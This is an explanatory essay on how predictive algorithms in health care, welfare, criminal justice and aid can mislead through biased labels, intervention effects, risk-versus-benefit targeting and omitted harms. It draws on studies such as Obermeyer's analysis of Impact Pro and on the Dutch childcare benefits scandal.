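New York's financial services and health regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, as FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped the improvements would go into a future version of the product. Neither they nor Optum appears to have published results from such a version, so the 84% figure still comes only from a test on past data.

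Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, found it "truly inconceivable" that other companies' algorithms did not have the same problem. Rode and Leida (2020) reported a possible exception in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*. They tested two of their own company's models on 135,247 Black people in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, and an equal number of White people of similar ages. Among the top 3% of scorers on one model, Black people had 21.5 chronic conditions on average and White people had 21.7. The models predict cost without using a person's past costs, which Rode and Leida believe helped to avoid bias.

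The population may also explain the result. Monthly spending in this sample was higher for Black people than for White people, at $978 compared with $915, although the two groups had almost the same number of recorded conditions. The data therefore lacked the spending gap that Obermeyer and colleagues had found. But the conditions were counted from insurance claims, which Rode and Leida acknowledge omit undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the test could miss a real disparity.

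*Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* (2022) describes this problem in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Black enrollees used fewer services than White enrollees, so their claims recorded fewer illnesses than those of equally sick White enrollees. A count of chronic conditions is therefore also a proxy, and it can understate the needs of the same patients whom a cost label disadvantages. Obermeyer and colleagues took their diagnoses from health records, which may have the same weakness, so the true gap could be larger than the one they measured.

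Two tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) show that racial disparities can occur even when an algorithm isn't trained to predict cost. The VA's Care Assessment Needs score estimates a veteran's risk of hospitalisation or death within a year. *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans*, a University of Pennsylvania study of 4.3 million veterans, found that the score missed a larger share of high-risk Black veterans than of high-risk White ones. Age was a major reason, since Black veterans were younger and the scores were equivalent once the researchers matched the groups on age. Fitting separate models by race did not close the gap in missed cases.

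The other tool, STORM, predicts overdoses, suicide-related events and deaths among veterans who take prescribed opioids. According to The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model*, Black veterans were less likely to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event than White veterans with similar scores. The score therefore overstated the risk of Black veterans relative to White ones. The real difference may be larger, because White veterans are more likely to seek care outside the VA, and VA records would miss events treated elsewhere.

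### Other ways a label misleads

Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of what they call target variable bias. One is outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between the recorded label and what it is meant to measure, such as when spending is used in place of need. The other four, selective labels, selection bias, confounding and intervention effects, arise when an organisation's decisions influence outcomes or determine which outcomes it records.

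**Selective labels** are outcomes that an organisation sees only for some people. A court must grant bail to learn whether a defendant would reoffend while on bail, and a lender must make a loan to learn whether the applicant would repay it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the real outcome, Y is the recorded one, and Z is 1 if the organisation observed the outcome and 0 if it didn't.

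In the invented city, 200 of 1,000 claims were overpaid, but staff checked only 100 and found 60 overpayments. The other 140 overpaid claims have Z = 0 and therefore Y = 0, the same Y value as claims that were paid correctly. A model trained on all 1,000 records would treat those 140 claims as correct. If the city trained only on the 100 checked claims, 60% of its examples would be overpaid, three times the true rate.

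**Selection bias** occurs when people's characteristics influence the earlier decisions, so that some groups are over- or under-represented in the outcome data. Single parents are 25% of the city's claimants but received 40 of the 100 checks. Engineers can correct for this by giving some records more weight, provided the files contain everything that influenced who was checked.

**Confounding** occurs when something missing from the files affected both the decision and the outcome. A caseworker might have checked a claim because the claimant sounded unsure about their income on the phone, which could also be a sign of an overpayment. If nobody wrote that down, the model cannot account for it. Guerdan and colleagues warn that standard methods of causal inference cannot fully solve this problem.

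**Intervention effects** occur when the decision changes the outcome. Suppose some patients have a 50% chance of going to hospital without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If they received extra care in the past, their records show a 20% rate. A model trained on those records would rank them below patients who never had extra care and went to hospital 30% of the time. A hospital that followed this ranking would withdraw extra care from the first group because the care had lowered their risk. The STORM evaluation excluded veterans in the top 5% of scores because the VA might already have reviewed their cases and reduced their risk.

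Research on how people work with algorithms has mostly ignored these problems. Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments and found that 66 assumed the label was the same as the real target, people and models had the same relevant information, and decisions did not affect outcomes. Such an experiment may show that a tool helps people predict the label, but it provides little evidence about whether they make better decisions.

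### When more information makes predictions worse

Engineers often give a model every feature they have, a practice known as the "kitchen sink" approach. They expect useful features to improve the predictions and the model to ignore the rest. But Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the label is biased, an extra feature can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the real outcome worse.

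Their main example is the use of arrests as a proxy for crime. A simplified, invented case can illustrate the problem. Two neighbourhoods each have 100 residents, of whom 50 commit an offence every year and 50 never do. Police arrest 80% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. After a year, 60 residents of the first neighbourhood and 90 of the second have no arrest record. The table shows what happens to these people over the next year.

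| Residents with no arrest record | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 60 | 90 |
| Offend the next year | 10 (17%) | 40 (44%) |
| Police arrest the next year | 8 (13%) | 8 (9%) |

A clean record is stronger evidence of innocence in a neighbourhood where police catch most offenders than in one where they catch few. But a model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood would give residents with clean records a score of 0.13 in the first neighbourhood and 0.09 in the second, ranking the group that offends less as the greater risk. Without neighbourhood, the model would give both groups a score of about 0.11. Over all 200 residents, adding neighbourhood makes the predictions of arrests more accurate but raises the average squared error in predicting offences from 0.23 to 0.25.

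The general result compares two predictions of a proxy Y′. One uses only the features X, while the other, written Ŷ, also uses the feature Z. When both are judged against the true outcome Y, the mean squared error with Z minus the error without it is

E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first two terms together give the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. The last term depends on whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions also have higher true outcomes. If they tend to have lower true outcomes, the covariance is negative and the whole expression is positive, so adding Z makes the predictions worse. For a single feature with a linear effect, this means designers should leave the feature out if, among otherwise similar people, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs.

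The rule is hard to apply because designers usually cannot observe the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests in an American county but no record of who later committed crimes, so they simulated future offences under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location improved the predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, but worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A court would need evidence about policing and crime beyond its arrest data to choose between these assumptions.

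A better test was possible in health care, because Obermeyer and colleagues had released artificial records, designed to resemble the real ones, that included both spending and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on these records to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic information. At every programme size, the model with fewer features identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients. This supports Rode and Leida's view that leaving out past costs can reduce bias even when the label is still cost.

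Removing demographic information does not always improve a model. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) studied a health risk score that relied on family history, which was less complete for Black participants. Without race, the score underestimated their risk. Adding race improved its calibration and raised the Black share of participants scoring in the top half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Here the bias came from an input, and including race helped correct for it.

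### If every target is a proxy

A developer might object that no recorded quantity is identical to health, safety or honesty, so every predictive system is open to the same criticism. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) agrees that measurement bias is inevitable, but adds that it is especially serious when it skews a label against a vulnerable group.

Cost is a dangerous proxy for need because it tends to understate the needs of people who have trouble getting care, and extra care could matter a great deal to them. Other errors in a label can do little harm. If a hospital spent 25% less than it should on every patient, ranking them by cost would put them in the same order as if it had spent the right amount. Random errors would harm the people who needed help and were missed, but no group would be consistently worse off.

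The gap between label and construct therefore matters if it is related to group membership or vulnerability. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients by race, but groups A and B in the equation could also be people with and without a car, or salaried and hourly workers. An auditor who compares only the groups recorded in the database may miss the people for whom the label is the worst proxy.

Mora-Delgado and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that only about 14% of the people who need palliative care each year receive it, so a model trained to predict who received it would mainly predict who had access. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* describes a British welfare fraud model whose label counted any inaccurate claim, including honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the model's errors varied with claimants' age and disability.

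Better measurement can sometimes narrow the gap between a proxy and the thing that matters. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) give the example of diabetes in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. A label based only on doctors' diagnoses would understate the risk in groups with less access to doctors. The national survey they used also gave participants a blood test, which can detect diabetes in undiagnosed people.

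An organisation can check its label without taking such measurements for everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a smaller group when a full study would cost too much. A hospital could examine a few hundred people chosen at random from its insurance lists, including those who rarely see a doctor, to find out whether people with the same score are equally sick.

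## Why an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision

A hospital with a score that measured sickness perfectly still would not know which patients its extra care would help. Risk is how likely something is to happen to a person, while effect is how much a particular action would change that likelihood. An organisation deciding whom to help usually needs to know the effect, but the standard tools predict risk.

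Suppose the hospital's programme has one place left and two patients could take it. The aim is to avoid an emergency admission in the coming year.

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Patient B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A hospital that ranks patients by risk gives the place to A, which prevents 0.05 admissions on average. Giving it to B would prevent 0.30, six times as many. A more accurate risk model would not change the choice, because the risks in the table are already exactly right.

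Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with help and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe, because each person either gets the help or does not. Researchers can estimate the average effect among people with the same features x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The most reliable way to measure the effect of help is a randomised trial. If chance decides who gets help, a difference in outcomes between similar people who did and did not get it reflects the effect of the help. To estimate risk, an organisation needs only records of what happened to people before the programme existed. Sharma and Wilder (2024) point out in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* that this convenience is one reason aid agencies, homelessness services and schools choose people by risk. Another is the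 belief that the people at highest risk also have the most to gain, which is false for A and B.

### Patients who looked safe because doctors treated them

Records of past outcomes can also mislead about risk when earlier care has already changed the outcome, which is called an intervention effect. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One model, made of readable rules, included the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

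Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. Testing the model on more records would not have exposed the danger of sending them home, since the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, but they could not read the network to find similar mistakes.

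Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with records of 14,199 patients and a newer kind of model whose terms people can read one by one. The model again gave lower risks to patients with asthma. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

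The models estimated the chance of death under whatever care similar patients had usually received, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the chance of death if that patient goes home. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses Y_t for the outcome when treatment is set to t. If Y = 1 means death and X is the patient's features, the doctor needs p(Y_home = 1 | X), but the models supplied p(Y = 1 | X). The two are equal only if past patients with the same features went home, or if the place of treatment makes no difference.

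Deleting the asthma term also gives the wrong risk estimate, because it treats asthma as irrelevant when asthma patients who stay out of hospital are at much higher risk. Few of them stayed out, so the records contain little evidence of how much higher the risk is, and doctors would have to estimate it from other knowledge.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

An organisation that acts on a prediction can make it come true or prevent it from coming true. For example, public employment services in several countries predict which jobseekers are at risk of long-term unemployment (12 months or more in Germany) and use the predictions to allocate support, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

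The same risk score can justify opposite policies. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, distinguish "doves", who give training to the jobseekers at highest risk, from "hawks", who consider those people hopeless and withhold it. Austria's employment service planned to sort people into three groups: those with good prospects over the next six months, those with bad prospects over the next two years, and everyone else, who would get most of the support. A jobseeker in the second group would get little help. If they stayed unemployed as a result, the prediction would count as correct.

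Using a prediction can also change the outcome it is about, which researchers call performativity. For example, if doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, many of the heart attacks never happen and the predictions look wrong.

The invented figures below show what happens to accuracy in two cases. An employment office used to train everyone but now withholds training from people with poor predicted prospects. A clinic used to treat no one but now treats patients at high predicted risk. Each group contains 100 people.

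| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers with poor prospects who stay unemployed | 60 | 80 |
| Other jobseekers who stay unemployed | 30 | 30 |
| AUC of the unemployment model | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| High-risk patients who have a heart attack | 40 | 15 |
| Other patients who have a heart attack | 10 | 10 |
| AUC of the heart attack model | 0.70 | 0.56 |

A manager who monitored only the AUC would keep the office's model, because its accuracy has risen, even though its use has put 20 more people out of work. The same manager would withdraw the clinic's model, whose use has prevented 25 heart attacks, because its accuracy has fallen almost to the level of guessing.

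Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical medical case. A hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it treats only those a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner as a result, which makes the model even better at separating short from long survival.

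They also prove a general result for a simple setting, in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If doctors now treat only patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment helps both kinds of patient, the AUC never falls. It rises both when a hospital that treated everyone takes a useful treatment away from some patients and when a hospital that treated no one starts to help some. The rise alone therefore doesn't show which has happened. In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for the decision.

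An organisation therefore has to measure what happened to the people, preferably by comparing similar groups treated with and without the model. Zezulka and Genin come closest to this for jobseekers, with a simulation based on administrative records of about 100,000 unemployed people in Switzerland in 2003. In the simulation, withholding training from the people at highest risk was no more efficient than giving them priority. The results also suggested that an employment service could reduce long-term unemployment further, and narrow the gap between women (43.6%) and men (39.7%), by predicting how each person would fare under each programme. Forcing the risk scores to satisfy two common fairness measures made both goals harder to reach. These results are estimates, because Switzerland did not try the policies.

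### Seven objections to predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to predictive optimisation in *Against Predictive Optimization*, and the first is the gap between predicting and deciding. Predictive optimisation requires machine learning, a prediction about the future and a decision about an individual. A college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades meets all three conditions. A college that ranks whole high schools by predicted grades does not, because its decision is not about individuals. The definition excludes software that sends police to particular areas for the same reason.

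Wang and colleagues looked for real examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, including news stories, machine learning papers and descriptions of modelling competitions. They found 47 possible cases and studied eight that were consequential, widespread, still in use and well enough documented. The eight tools predict reoffending before trial (COMPAS), child maltreatment (the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Pennsylvania), job performance (HireVue), dropping out of college (EAB Navigate), creditworthiness (Upstart), suicide (Facebook), medical risk (Impact Pro) and life insurance risk (Velogica).

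The objections follow the steps of building and using such a tool:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Courts set higher bail for defendants who seem likely to reoffend, but higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.
2. The label may not match what people care about, as when the Allegheny tool predicts foster care placements in place of maltreatment.
3. The training data may not resemble the people the tool scores. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts detain too many people.
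4. Many outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. Epic, an American health software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, but a 2021 study found 0.63.
5. Technical adjustments cannot remove all differences in performance between groups. Oregon withdrew a child welfare tool after critics published findings of racial bias in the Allegheny tool, which it resembled.
6. People cannot effectively contest the decisions, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation saves. A fault in the Allegheny software produced wrong risk scores for some families, who had no way to find out.
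7. People change their behaviour in response to the measure. A proposed American rule would have given kidneys to the patients with the most predicted years of life after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, which weakened the incentive to look after their kidneys.

The last objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A score relies on features that correlate with the outcome, such as a defendant's attitude to violence. Once people know that a feature counts, they can change it without changing the outcome. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and a defendant who wants to be released can disagree regardless of what they believe. Borrowers take out store credit cards they do not need in order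 to raise their credit scores. These tactics make the score less accurate and favour people who know how the system works. Paying bills on time does not cause these problems, because it changes the outcome itself.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these tools fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that developers should have to justify them. They checked eight tools against seven objections and found at least some evidence for all 56 combinations, but in 34 the evidence was partial or circumstantial, often drawn from a similar tool or from their own reasoning. They attribute this largely to companies' secrecy, which is plausible. Still, the case against COMPAS and the Allegheny tool is much better documented than the case against Velogica, for which the evidence is partial on all seven objections. The eight tools were also not a random sample of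 the 47, so the findings provide little evidence of how serious the problems are in less consequential uses.

### When a prediction is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues (2015) defend prediction with the example of an umbrella. Whether to carry one depends on whether it will rain, and carrying it does not affect the rain. If getting wet is five times as unpleasant as carrying an umbrella, a commuter should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, and needs no experiment to decide this. Kleinberg and colleagues call such decisions prediction policy problems and argue that they are common and important.

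The umbrella example works because the commuter already knows what an umbrella does and can expect it to work equally well on every rainy day, whereas extra care helps A and B to different degrees. A risk score is therefore enough to guide a decision when the action has a known effect on everyone with the same score, or at least when the effect grows with the score.

Their main policy example is hip and knee replacement. Patients who die within a year of the operation go through surgery and a painful recovery for little benefit, so they propose predicting those deaths and giving the operations to other patients. They estimate that replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year in Medicare and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year.

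Wang and colleagues object that this delays nearly four useful operations for every futile one it prevents. The model also assumes that patients with the same risk of death benefit equally, although some have more pain to relieve or recover faster. Wang and colleagues say they have found no policy problem in which a prediction alone identifies the best action. The surgery model avoids the original form of the asthma mistake because every patient in the data had the operation, so it predicts what happens to patients who have surgery. Its weakness is how it values the operation for those who survive. A hospital could reduce this problem by using the score only for the very riskiest patients and asking them what they want. Wang and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker against a scheme limited to the riskiest 1%.

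Deciding how much cash to give poor households can be more like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, in that the choice depends mostly on a prediction. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries, home to half the world's poor, to study how governments could reduce poverty through direct transfers. A household that falls a dollar a day short of the poverty line needs a dollar a day, so the difficult part is predicting how much each household consumes. The paper assumes that transfers leave other income unchanged, which makes this a pure prediction problem. Reviews of real programmes find that recipients tend to work and earn more, so the assumption probably understates how much transfers reduce poverty.

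Another argument for predictive tools is that human judgement is inconsistent and expensive. Two judges may treat the same defendant differently, and officials need not say what they are trying to achieve. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts, and its designers have to name a target that others can criticise. Wang and colleagues accept that an ideal version would have most of these advantages, but reply that simple formulas, which staff can work out by hand, are about as accurate as machine learning in a range of tasks. This finding weakens the case for complex models but still supports using formulas over individual discretion. It also fits the evidence on COMPAS, whose 137 features gave it almost no advantage over a model with two. But COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, so formulas do not always predict better than people.

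Three of the seven objections apply equally to human decisions. A judge who sets high bail after guessing that a defendant will reoffend does the same damage as a judge who follows a score. Caseworkers also can't foresee events that are unpredictable for a model. And when groups differ in how often an outcome occurs, calibration conflicts with equal false positive rates in risk estimates made by people too.

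The other four problems affect people in a different form. Officials may confuse arrests with crimes, but they can look beyond a single label. A judge who moves to a quieter county brings habits from the old one but can notice the difference, while a national tool repeats its error in every court that uses it. Officials can be as opaque as software, though a claimant can ask them for reasons. Applicants tell interviewers what they want to hear, although an interviewer's judgement is harder to game than a fixed formula. An organisation that returns from a predictive tool to unaided judgement would therefore keep some of the problems and add inconsistency.

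### Choosing by need and choosing by benefit

Several field experiments show how often the people at highest risk also gain the most. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed an experiment with over 53,000 community college students in New York City. The colleges sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

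If the colleges could remind only some students, the best policy would be to give priority to those with a middling chance of applying and put those with a low chance last. In one of the two years, reminding half the students in this way would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding all of them. Giving priority to the students least likely to apply, which might seem the natural choice, did very badly.

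A simple model fits this pattern. Suppose a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by 1.65. A 50% chance of applying rises to 62%, a gain of 12 percentage points, while a 5% chance rises to only 8%, a gain of 3 points. A text message can prompt an undecided student to apply, but it does little for one who has dropped out or doesn't intend to apply.

The relationship between risk and benefit differs in other programmes. Sharma and Wilder reanalysed five randomised trials, covering grants to very poor families in India, job training, acupuncture for headaches, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, and small school classes. In most, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain, and job training showed no visible relationship. Choosing people by risk generally looked somewhat better than choosing them at random, but the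 difference was not statistically clear.

Choosing by predicted effect clearly beat choosing by risk only in the trial of class sizes. In the other trials, the datasets were too small or lacked the detail needed to predict who would benefit. Sharma and Wilder also simulated a planner with much better estimates by letting the model use people's actual outcomes. With these estimates, choosing by effect did better in all five trials, and it usually still did better after they biased the estimates. No agency could have that information in advance, so the simulation shows the possible benefit of better data, not what an agency could achieve today.

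*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed comparison, and is about payments in rural Kenya by GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded. The charity offered about $1,000, or 75% of average annual household spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The study covered 653 villages and 4,749 eligible households, and interviewers returned 9 to 31 months after the payments were due to begin.

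The researchers used 16 characteristics recorded beforehand, such as household size and major assets, to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would change its situation. They made each prediction with models trained on other households, to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. They then compared the poorest half with the half predicted to gain most.

| Consumption | Poorest half | Half that gains most |
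|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the payment, compared with the average | 31% lower | 25% higher |
| Effect of the payment on household consumption | Baseline | 64% larger than in the poorest half |

The gains from choosing by benefit were 51% of the average effect for consumption, but only 19% for assets and 18% for income. The poorest half gained as much as the households predicted to gain most on an index of skipped meals and similar hardships, but total food consumption rose about twice as much among the households predicted to gain most.

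A larger total gain does not settle who should get the money, because an extra dollar matters more to a poorer household. Haushofer and colleagues allowed for this by valuing consumption y at

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

When α is close to 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. As α rises, dollars that go to poorer people count for more. The formula also describes caution about risk, so α can be interpreted by how someone values a gamble. A planner who had to choose between the two halves would prefer the poorest only if α were as high as that of someone who values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $36 to $38. Someone with the average α measured in a Nairobi laboratory would value the same gamble at about $49. In the published version of the study, from 2025, Haushofer and colleagues also conclude that choosing only by deprivation is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely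 redistributive".

This is strong evidence, but it comes from one programme in villages that were fairly equal and ethnically homogeneous. All the eligible households were poor, so the study compares poor households with even poorer ones. In Rwanda, *Cash versus Kind* (2021) compared cash with a child nutrition programme and found that the households that did better with cash on one outcome were often not the ones that did better with it on another. Matching households to the better programme could help an agency with a narrow goal but added little to broad measures of welfare. A ranking by benefit therefore also depends on which benefit someone chooses as the objective.

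### How maximising benefit passes over the worst-off

Choosing B prevents more harm but leaves A with a 90% chance of an emergency admission. To justify choosing A by the same calculation, the hospital would have to count harm to A as more than six times as important as harm to B. Sharma and Wilder's simulation produced similar numbers. In cases where choosing by effect worked at all, choosing by risk typically did better only if the planner gave someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th.

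The circumstances that make people need help can also limit how much they gain from it. In Kenya, large households with several working-age adults gained most, perhaps because one member could try a new business while the others kept earning. Households headed by widows, or with few working-age adults, gained less. Haushofer and colleagues warn that directing money to the households that use it best may deepen existing inequalities, especially where discrimination keeps some groups out of good markets and jobs.

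Some people would also reject any comparison of benefits, perhaps because they think a public service owes help to whoever is worst off, even if it could achieve more by helping others. Sharma and Wilder accept that an agency with this view may do better to select people directly by vulnerability.

An estimated benefit may also be low because of the particular help on offer. Zezulka and Genin worry that jobseekers labelled high-risk may resemble people who were given ineffective programmes in the past. If so, the records would make these jobseekers look beyond help. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving the poorest households larger or longer-lasting support, or other services alongside the cash. The figures for A and B describe only one programme. If a different programme could cut A's risk from 0.90 to 0.50, A, who has the greater need, would also gain more from it than B gains from the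 existing one.

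## Harms the objective does not count

A place in a care programme rarely harms the patient who gets it, but a fraud check or a refusal can do serious harm, which an organisation may leave out of its calculations. An omitted harm is any harm to the people scored, or to others, that the objective does not include. Omitting a harm has the same effect on a decision as including it with a weight of zero.

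### A cut-off that depends on the cost of mistakes

Suppose the invented city can now hire as many inspectors as it wants. Checking an overpaid claim gains B, checking a correctly paid claim costs C, and leaving a claim alone gains and costs nothing. If p is the chance that a claim is overpaid, the expected value of checking it is

pB − (1 − p)C

The check is worthwhile if this is above zero, which means pB > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the city should act when

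p > C / (B + C)

Suppose each correct check gains the city 10 units after staff costs, and each wasted check uses 1 unit of staff time. The cut-off probability for investigating a family is then 1/11, or about 0.09. But a wrongly investigated family may lose a day's pay or wait weeks for its money. If that harm counts as 5 units, the total loss from a wasted check rises to 6 units and the cut-off rises to 6/16, or 0.375.

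The table applies both cut-offs to the city's 1,000 claims, of which 200 are overpaid. The scores are calibrated.

| Score | Claims | Overpaid | Correctly paid | Value of checking them all, C = 1 | Value of checking them all, C = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 560 | 360 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 340 | 40 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 240 | 360 | −840 |
| 0.08 | 500 | 40 | 460 | −60 | −2,360 |

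With a cut-off of 0.09, the city checks 500 claimants, 340 of whom it had paid correctly. With a cut-off of 0.375, it checks 200, 100 of whom it had paid correctly. The higher cut-off spares 240 correctly paid claimants a check, but the city misses 60 more overpayments.

In the city's own accounts, checking 500 people is worth 1,260 units and checking 200 is worth 900, so checking 500 looks better. With the harm to families included, checking 500 people produces a net loss of 440 units, while checking 200 produces a net gain of 400. The model and its accuracy are the same in both cases.

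The calculation so far treats a check as harmless to people who were overpaid. If it harms them by 5 units too, B falls to 5 and the cut-off rises to 6/11, or about 0.55. Failing to check can also do harm, because an unnoticed overpayment keeps growing and leaves the family with a larger debt. A complete value for B would include the debt that an early check prevents.

If the city has staff for only 100 checks, both cut-offs produce the same list, because the staff run out before the score falls to 0.40. Counting the harm then changes the list only if some people would suffer more than others. If wrongly investigating a claimant would cause a loss of 16 units, the cut-off for that claimant is 16/26, or about 0.62, so a score of 0.60 would not justify a check.

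### Choices made before the calculation

The formula takes as given which actions are available and which things count. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) examines how designers decide both. An optimisation problem has an objective, one or more decision variables that the organisation can change, and constraints that its choices must satisfy. Choosing each of these involves a value judgement.

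The city's model can vary only which claims are checked. It has no option to redesign a confusing form or telephone people first, so it never compares an inspection with either. Laufer and colleagues point out that defining the decision this way also leaves out the questions of who is in control and whether they should be.

**What is fixed.** The city might treat its staff budget and repayment rules as fixed, although both are policies that somebody could change. Designers also often divide a large problem into smaller ones and treat the answer to one as fixed when solving the next. Laufer and colleagues describe a transport authority that first decides how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and then sets its tolls, although each decision affects the other.

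A company that chooses a textile supplier by cost alone may move its orders to a factory with dangerous working conditions. If the objective leaves out working conditions, Laufer and colleagues call the omission careless when the designers did not know about the danger and deliberate when they did. The objective is the same in both cases, so an investigator needs other evidence, such as emails or meeting minutes, to tell them apart.

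A model may treat each decision as separate even though an organisation uses it repeatedly over time, which leaves out feedback loops. Laufer and colleagues give the example of predictive policing software, which keeps sending officers to places where police have already recorded crime.

### Who bears the harm, and when

A city that wanted a fuller value for C could list the harms by who bears them and when.

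| Omitted harm | Who bears it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stress and lost time | The person checked and their household | During the check |
| Debt | The household, and other creditors it can no longer pay | For months or years afterwards |
| Lost benefits | Eligible people whom the office refuses or suspends | From the decision until someone corrects it |
| Damaged trust | Claimants, people who hear about their cases, and services that need their cooperation | After the case closes |
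| People who stop applying | Eligible people who never enter the system | From the next round of applications |
| Distorted data | Future claimants who resemble those the office checked or refused | When engineers next train a model or revise the rules |

The harms lower in the table are generally harder to find in an organisation's records. For example, a benefits office can count appeals and debts, but it has no records of people who decided not to apply.

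A published taxonomy can help the city find harms missing from its own list. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 pieces of computing research and identifies five types of harm. Allocative harms are losses of money or opportunity. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people, who may have to put in extra effort to use it. Representational harms include stereotyping and demeaning a group. Interpersonal harms include losses of privacy and wellbeing, and societal harms affect whole communities or institutions.

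Representational harm is the most useful addition to the city's table. If officials treat families of one nationality as likely cheats, they wrong those families even when every payment arrives on time. The taxonomy doesn't assign weights to the harms. It sorts them by kind, so the city would still need to work out who bears them and for how long.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office used an algorithm to look for parents cheating the childcare benefit system, and thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). The accusations did so much damage because of the penalties that followed. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), which covers a parliamentary inquiry, reports that between 2004 and 2019 the office stopped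 parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. Officials assumed that families who made minor paperwork errors were committing fraud, and they specifically targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

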